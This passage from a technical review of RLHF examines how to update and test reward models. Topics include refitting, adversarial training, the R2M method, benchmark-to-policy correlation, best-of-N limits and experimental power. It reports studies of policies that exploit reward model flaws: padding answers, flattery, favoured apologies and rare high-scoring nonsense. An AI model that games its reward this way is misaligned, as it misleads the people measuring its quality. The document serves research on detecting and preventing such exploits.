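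Other methods combine the old labels with unlabelled responses from the current policy. *MetaRM* (2024) aims to restore the reward model's ability to tell the new responses apart. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), it does this by learning more from the original pairs that best separate the new responses' scores. Wider separation is useful only if the ranking is right, which can't be checked without labels for the new responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to unlabelled responses during PPO and reports that the policy improves faster.

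### Training on responses that exploit the reward model

A developer can also search for exploits before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) generates responses that outscore an ordinary response from the fine-tuned starting model but on which two reward models strongly disagree. It pairs each with the ordinary response, labels the ordinary one as preferred, adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer succeeded.

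These labels rest on the assumption that every high-scoring, disputed response is bad, which no person checks. The assumption is wrong when a response is unusual but good, and training on such pairs would teach the reward model to penalise originality. The search also misses errors that both reward models share, because it relies on disagreement between them. The failed attack therefore shows only that the reward model resists one search method, and a policy may still find other kinds of exploits.

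### R2M and the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a small part of the reward model after every policy update. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model, unlike the penalties in the previous section, which subtract a number computed from them. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the trainer saves its final-layer hidden states for every token.
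2. The reward model reads each response and computes its own last hidden state, H. An attention module uses H to select information from the policy's states and produces a second vector, Ĥ.
3. The reward head scores a mixture of H and Ĥ, and the trainer uses the scores to update the policy.
4. The trainer collects the updated policy's hidden states for the same responses, then trains the attention module and the reward head. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

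If S is the matrix of the policy's hidden states, the attention module computes

Ĥ = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v W_o, with q = H W_q, k = S W_k and v = S W_v

where the W matrices are learned and d is the module's internal width. At step t of T, the head receives

H_final = ω H + (1 − ω) Ĥ, with ω = max(½ + ½ cos(πt/T), Ω)

For the Llama policy, Ω is 0.6, so the share of Ĥ grows from zero to 40% over roughly the first 44% of training and then stays there.

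The preference pairs need no annotator. In each group, the response with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. The training loss combines two terms:

L_BT = −log σ(r_highest − r_lowest)

L_GRE = −Σ p_j log p_j, with p = softmax((r − mean(r)) / std(r))

L = 0.7 L_BT + 0.3 L_GRE

L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. L_GRE, the group reward entropy, is low when one response stands out from the rest. Huang and colleagues added it because the reward model gave nearly identical scores to similar responses late in training, and they say it enlarges the gaps. But L_GRE depends only on the relative spacing of the scores, because standardising removes their scale, as it does in GRPO. They also argue that random scoring noise averages out, but a consistent preference for longer answers wouldn't.

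The table compares R2M with RLOO and three simpler variants. "More offline training" first trains the reward model on labelled pairs for the same prompts. "Head-only updates" applies R2M's losses to the reward head without the policy's hidden states. "R2M, frozen" uses the hidden states but never trains the module that takes them as input. The first four columns give AlpacaEval 2 win rates (LC means length-controlled), and the last gives a separate Pythia policy's win rates on Reddit summaries. All values are percentages.

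| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, LC | Qwen2.5-3B, raw | Llama3-8B, LC | Llama3-8B, raw | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 21.9 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| More offline training | 22.8 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Head-only updates | 23.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| R2M, frozen | 15.8 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 31.2 | 34.5 | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Compared with RLOO, R2M raised the raw win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points, the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 to 6.1 points, and the summarisation win rate by 6.3 points. It also made the Llama policy's responses shorter. These results were measured on trained policies, but the tables don't report the spread across training seeds.

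Training a reward head on its own rankings can damage the policy. On summaries, these head-only updates did 8.4 points worse than RLOO, although according to the paper's text they outperform ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy's hidden states seem to help, since replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate to 25.4%, below RLOO's 28.4%.

The preference pairs contribute less than the design suggests. Without L_BT, R2M uses no preference pairs, yet the Llama policy still reached win rates of 31.5% length-controlled and 35.7% raw, which keeps about half of the length-controlled gain over RLOO and two thirds of the raw gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how R2M spaces the rewards, which can change how quickly a policy learns. R2M's policies also moved further from their starting point, and the paper doesn't compare win rates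 at equal KL.

The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels it hadn't produced, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy's hidden states and to 78.6% with the Llama policy's. This is good evidence that R2M did more than reinforce its own errors, though the test responses came from the dataset rather than the trained policies.

The added computation is small, but, like the energy-loss penalty, R2M needs a trainer that can read the policy's final layer.

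### How often to refit and what to keep

When Ackermann and colleagues varied how often they refit the reward model, refitting every 100,000 samples gave a higher gold score at the same KL than refitting more often. They suspect the cause is PPO's critic, which has to learn each new reward from scratch and was still inaccurate during roughly the first 20,000 samples. GRPO and RLOO have no critic, so shorter intervals may suit them better. R2M can update at every step because it trains so few parameters.

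The results from Wolf and colleagues suggest keeping all the old labels where practical, though the reward model then trains on four times as many pairs in the fourth round as in the first. If that is impractical, a mix of old and new labels is slightly better than the newest labels alone. Using ensemble disagreement to choose which responses to label hasn't clearly beaten choosing at random.

The developer also has to decide where the policy restarts after each reward model update. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the fine-tuned starting model every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the latest policy, but their policies kept improving. They usually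 used a KL coefficient of 0.05 or 0.1, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, so the policies in Ackermann's experiments had probably degraded less before each refit. Continuing from the latest policy looks safer if the reward model is refitted before quality collapses.

None of these studies combines refitting with an edit to the reward model's activations or head. If the refit changes the whole network, the old bias direction may no longer represent the same feature, so the developer has to find it again. If the refit changes only the head, training on labels that favour length can restore the weights that an earlier edit removed. Projecting the bias direction out of the hidden states at α = 1, during both refitting and scoring, keeps the new head from using it. The head can still use other directions that represent length, so the developer should check the bias again on current responses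 after each refit.

### How updating can fail

When a reward model is trained on labels derived from its own scores, the training can reinforce its errors. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. R2M's labelling rule would not correct such an error by itself. If the one apologetic response in a group scores highest, the rule labels it as preferred, and minimising L_BT widens the gap between its score and that of the rejected response.

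Labels based on what the policy usually writes have a similar weakness, because people may not prefer those responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs. In one version, a second model groups responses that imply one another, and a response from the largest group counts as preferred. In a reimplementation by Ackermann and colleagues, this method won 57.1% of summary comparisons, compared with 62.9% for PPO, although its results varied widely between seeds. When self-produced labels reinforce an error, the training score rises while a held-out evaluator's rating stays flat or falls. An evaluator trained on the same preference labels may share the error and fail to detect it.

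Updating the reward model also makes scores from different steps incomparable, like the scores of any two reward models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that scores depend on the distribution of responses used to train the reward model, too. A drop in the average score after a refit therefore doesn't mean that the policy got worse. Huang and colleagues treat R2M's higher reward curve as a sign of more effective training, but the reward model producing that curve had also changed. A fixed held-out evaluator would show no jump at the refit, because the policy's responses haven't changed. The developer can also measure the shift by scoring a saved set of responses with each version. Standardising the scores, as Wolf and colleagues do before comparing reward models, removes differences in offset and scale but not changes in ranking.

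The policy and reward model can also drift together. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the reward model shapes the policy while the policy determines the data for the next reward model. Errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses. If every response contains a bulleted list, no new pair compares a list with plain prose, so even perfect labels can't show that people would prefer the prose. The reward model may then rank current pairs accurately while overall quality falls. A held-out evaluator would also miss the decline if it only compared current responses with one another, but it would detect the decline by comparing them with saved responses from the starting policy.

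## Testing whether the change reached the policy

A developer can test a changed reward model with pairwise accuracy, best-of-N selection, a training run compared with a matched run on the original reward, repeats of both runs with new seeds, or human evaluation. Each test is stronger than the one before it but takes more resources. Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N need little enough compute to repeat for every candidate edit, but neither involves training a policy.

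### What pairwise accuracy establishes

Measuring the reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs of responses is a quick way to catch an edit that missed its target or damaged the model. But the pairs usually come from other language models, and a reward model that ranks them well may rank the policy's responses badly. Of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, the most accurate on an existing preference dataset (76.2%) was the least accurate on the policy's responses (58.7%). Pairs sampled from the starting policy give a more relevant test, if the developer can get them labelled.

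Two reward models can also reach the same accuracy for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out a judgment before they pick a response. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each model then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

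The reward models' written judgments suggest a reason for the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro compared them with reference explanations and found that 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on one benchmark rested on the wrong reasons, versus 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. A typical error would be to prefer the more sympathetic answer because it uses bullet points. The comparison covers only two reward models, so other differences between them could explain the collapse. Developers also can't run this check on a scalar reward model, which outputs a score without reasons.

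*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for scalar scores. A reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a policy that scored higher on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model gained reward by writing longer responses, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its response length much more stable. Some benchmarks may predict policy performance better than others. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, claims to correlate better with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks do.

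### Why best-of-N is a weaker test than training

Best-of-N shows whether an edit changes which of the policy's existing responses comes out on top. How far this selection can move the output distribution has a simple limit. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, it has density N u^(N−1), so the KL divergence from the starting policy is

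∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though researchers often treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also derives it. If a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. For long responses, the bound is usually close. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. At N = 64 and δ = one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats.

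The KL bound for best-of-N is about 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 4.5 at N = 256. Policy training has no such bound. In the iterated-RLHF experiments of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, policies trained for a single round exceeded 200 nats, and best-of-N would need about 10⁸⁷ samples per prompt to match that. Policy training clearly puts more pressure on the reward model, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because reinforcement learning also increases KL through changes that don't affect the score.

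Best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, because the policy has to sample a response before the reward model can select it. This limit matters most for rare exploits. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of high-scoring nonsense once in a million responses. A best-of-64 test on 500 prompts draws 32,000 samples and has about a 3% chance of including the nonsense. A long training run may eventually sample it, and each update can then make it more common until it appears in most responses.

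If an edit to the reward model gives bad results in best-of-N sampling, that is a good reason to abandon it, since best-of-N applies only light optimization pressure. A good result shows only that the edit is worth testing in a training run.

### RewardBench 2's PPO experiments

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well their benchmark predicts both kinds of use. On most of its questions, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection.

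They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.1 on nine evaluation tasks. Nine reward models matched the policy, meaning they started from the policy model or a later version of it, and their training data included the collection that supplied the PPO prompts. Three more, also built on the policy model, scored badly because the team trained them on reversed labels. The other five differed from the policy in either their base model or their training prompts. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so their values can't be compared.

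| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, while their policies differed by 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Across the nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. The benchmark did identify reward models that were bad enough to harm a policy.

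Best-of-16 scores were misleading when the reward model's base model didn't match the policy's. The reward model that scored highest on both the benchmark and best-of-16 trained a policy that reached only 54.5, 0.4 points above its starting score. Malik and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient and repeated the runs that used Llama-based reward models, but the gap remained. They found the same pattern on other accuracy benchmarks. The experiments don't establish why a shared lineage matters so much, and all of them trained the same policy model.

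These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen across several hyperparameter settings, so they don't show any later decline from overoptimisation. An average over capability tests is also a poor measure of verbosity or flattery.

A rise in the reward model's benchmark accuracy from 55% to 65% is weak evidence that the policy improved. An edit can also make the policy much less verbose without changing its average capability score, so only measuring the targeted behaviour can show whether the edit had an effect.

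Editing the reward model's head or activations also leaves its base model and training prompts unchanged, so there is little reason to expect the edit to repair a mismatch with the policy. A developer should check for a mismatch before choosing which reward model to edit. A mismatch doesn't always prevent transfer, though. *BiasReducer* paired a Mistral-based reward model with Qwen and Llama policies in its GRPO runs, and the length of the policies' responses still changed.

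### A matched training run

To find out whether an edit changes a policy, the developer has to train one with the edit and another without it. The comparison is most informative under these conditions:

1. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same prompts, order, hyperparameters and random seed. Only the reward differs.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout both runs and measures each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting policy on the same held-out prompts.
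3. The comparison covers checkpoints at equal KL as well as at equal steps.
4. The evaluator played no part in training the policy, labelling the reward model's data or choosing the strength of the edit.
5. The evaluation measures the targeted behaviour, other behaviours that the reward model might favour, and quality, each separately.

Comparing runs only at equal training steps can make a policy that has been optimised less look more robust. Suppose the share of verbose responses starts at 50% and rises by four points per unit of √KL, whether the policy trains on the original or the edited reward model. The edit has not weakened the link between optimisation and verbosity. But it has also compressed the scores, so the policy learns more slowly and gives fewer verbose responses at the same step.

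| Training steps | Original reward: KL | Original reward: verbose | Edited reward: KL | Edited reward: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 62% | 4 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 70% | 9 | 62% |

After 1,000 steps, the edit seems to have kept verbosity eight percentage points lower than it would have been. But at a KL of 9, the policies trained on the edited and original rewards are both verbose 62% of the time. The developer could have gotten the same policy by training on the original reward and stopping at step 500.

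A third run can test this explanation by using the original reward, rescaled so that its scores for each prompt vary only as much as the edited reward's. If that policy is also less verbose, weaker optimisation explains at least part of the improvement. This control works with PPO or RLOO, but not with GRPO, which would cancel the rescaling.

Comparing policies at equal KL can mislead when the edit targets length, because a response's KL divergence adds up over its tokens. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence is 15 nats for a 300-token response and 12 for a 240-token response. A policy that writes shorter responses can therefore look closer to its starting point even if its average KL per token is the same. Reporting KL per token beside the total makes this visible.

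Word counts and pattern matches can independently measure length and formatting. To measure flattery or misplaced confidence, the developer needs a judge, and should also use it to check behaviours the change did not target. Measuring only length would have missed the rise in expressed confidence that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found under a length penalty. A combined preference score can hide this kind of side effect, because a gain in one attribute can offset a loss in another.

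### How many responses and how many runs

Rare behaviours need large samples. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, a two-sided comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses per arm. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For rates of 8% and 4%, the sycophancy rates of the two trained Qwen policies in *BiasReducer*, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550. With the 100 prompts that the team used, the power is only about 22%.

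| Rates to tell apart | Responses per arm |
|---|---|
| 74% and 58% | about 135 |
| 11% and 3% | about 155 |
| 8% and 4% | about 550 |
| 8% and 6% | about 2,550 |

The formula assumes independent responses, such as one response to each of 550 prompts. Five responses to each of 110 prompts would give less information, because a prompt that elicits flattery once tends to elicit it again. For the same reason, using the same prompts in both arms makes the comparison more precise if the developer analyses the answers as pairs.

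Errors by the judge further increase the number of responses needed. If the judge catches 80% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others, true rates of 8% and 4% appear as 11% and 8%. The difference shrinks from four percentage points to three, and the developer needs about 1,500 responses per arm to detect it.

Sampling more responses reduces the uncertainty about these two policies, but not the variation between training seeds. If the true sycophancy rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the developer uses. Detecting a four-point effect with 80% power would then take at least four runs per arm, and more in practice, because the developer has to estimate the variation between seeds from those same few runs.

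Results from a few seeds can be misleading. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play Connect Four, with and without an extra reward that another language model assigned to individual moves. Over the first three seeds, the extra reward lowered the win rate by 5.6 percentage points. One seed accounted for the whole difference, and all ten of its lost wins repeated the same sequence of moves, so playing more games with those policies would have added little information. Seven more seeds gave two increases, two decreases and three ties, with differences from −17.2 to +16.7 points.

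A simple check is to run each seed with and without the edit and count how many pairs differ in the intended direction. If the edit has no effect, three pairs will all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time. Getting that probability below 5% requires six pairs.

### What human evaluation adds

Human evaluation can find errors that the reward model and an AI judge share, and it is the only one of these tests that shows whether people notice the change. Evaluators should see the two policies' responses side by side, in random order and without labels. A developer needs about 780 independent comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split with 80% power, and collecting that many for every checkpoint is often too expensive. It is cheaper to have people check a random sample of the AI judge's verdicts to estimate its error rates, and to reserve the full comparison for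 the final policies.

Evaluators' overall preferences are a poor measure of whether some edits worked. If the original annotators favoured long answers, new evaluators may too, and a policy that has stopped padding its answers could lose the comparison. The developer should also ask evaluators specific questions, such as whether a response contains unneeded material, or have them compare responses of similar length. People also miss factual errors outside their expertise, so on technical prompts, checking whether answers are correct gives better evidence than asking which ones people prefer.

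### Diagnosing a null result

If the two runs end with equally verbose policies, the edit to the reward model may be useless, or it may never have affected the updates. Luan and colleagues' checks help distinguish the reward a developer declared from the reward the training code delivers and the objective the updates optimise.

In a set of Connect Four experiments, the intended training signal differed from the one the policies received. The extra reward came from a stored table of 9,954 scored moves, and about 80% of the scores agreed in direction with a rule-based reference. But in the first batch of runs, only 34% of lookups found a score in one type of run and 43% in another, and the remaining moves received no extra reward. The declared objective for the language-model policies was to make moves less probable after a below-average result. In 1,400 logged updates, however, the overall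 weight on the recorded moves was always positive, between 0.25 and 1.25. The training was therefore imitating a teacher's moves with varying strength, so comparing win rates could not show how the declared method performs. The evidence comes entirely from games, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are in RLHF.

The same three checks apply to an edited reward model:

- **Declared.** The developer sends saved pairs of responses to the reward model through the address or object that the trainer uses. If the scores match the original model's, the server may still hold the old weights, or the activation hook may not be running.
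- **Delivered.** The developer logs each reward before and after every later step. A clamp can remove a penalty, and a custom function that returns no value for some samples can leave it out.
- **Optimised.** The developer scores saved groups of responses with both reward models, runs the trainer's own advantage calculation, and compares how strongly the advantages depend on length within each group. With GRPO, the reward for verbosity can fall by 80% while the advantages stay the same.

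None of these checks needs a training run, so it makes sense to do them before paying for one.

If the edit passes all three, reversing its sign can show whether the policy responds to that part of the reward. In another experiment with three seeds, Luan and colleagues added a rule-based reward for individual moves to the reward for winning. The policies won 57.2% of games without the added reward, 46.7% with it and 2.8% with its sign reversed, so the added reward influenced training but didn't help. For a length correction, the reversed version would reward longer answers. If the policy's answers then grow, the policy can learn from this signal. The original correction was then probably too weak, or offset by other parts of the reward. If the answers don't grow, the policy's responses to each prompt may vary too little in length for the reward to act on, or the run may be too short.

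The evaluation can also hide a real effect. In one Connect Four position, a policy repeatedly proposed an illegal move, and the surrounding code substituted a legal one that missed an immediate win, so the recorded result reflected the substitute move as well as the policy. Similarly, an evaluation script that cuts every response off at 500 tokens could hide the effect of a length edit, because policies that write 600 and 900 tokens would both be recorded as writing 500.
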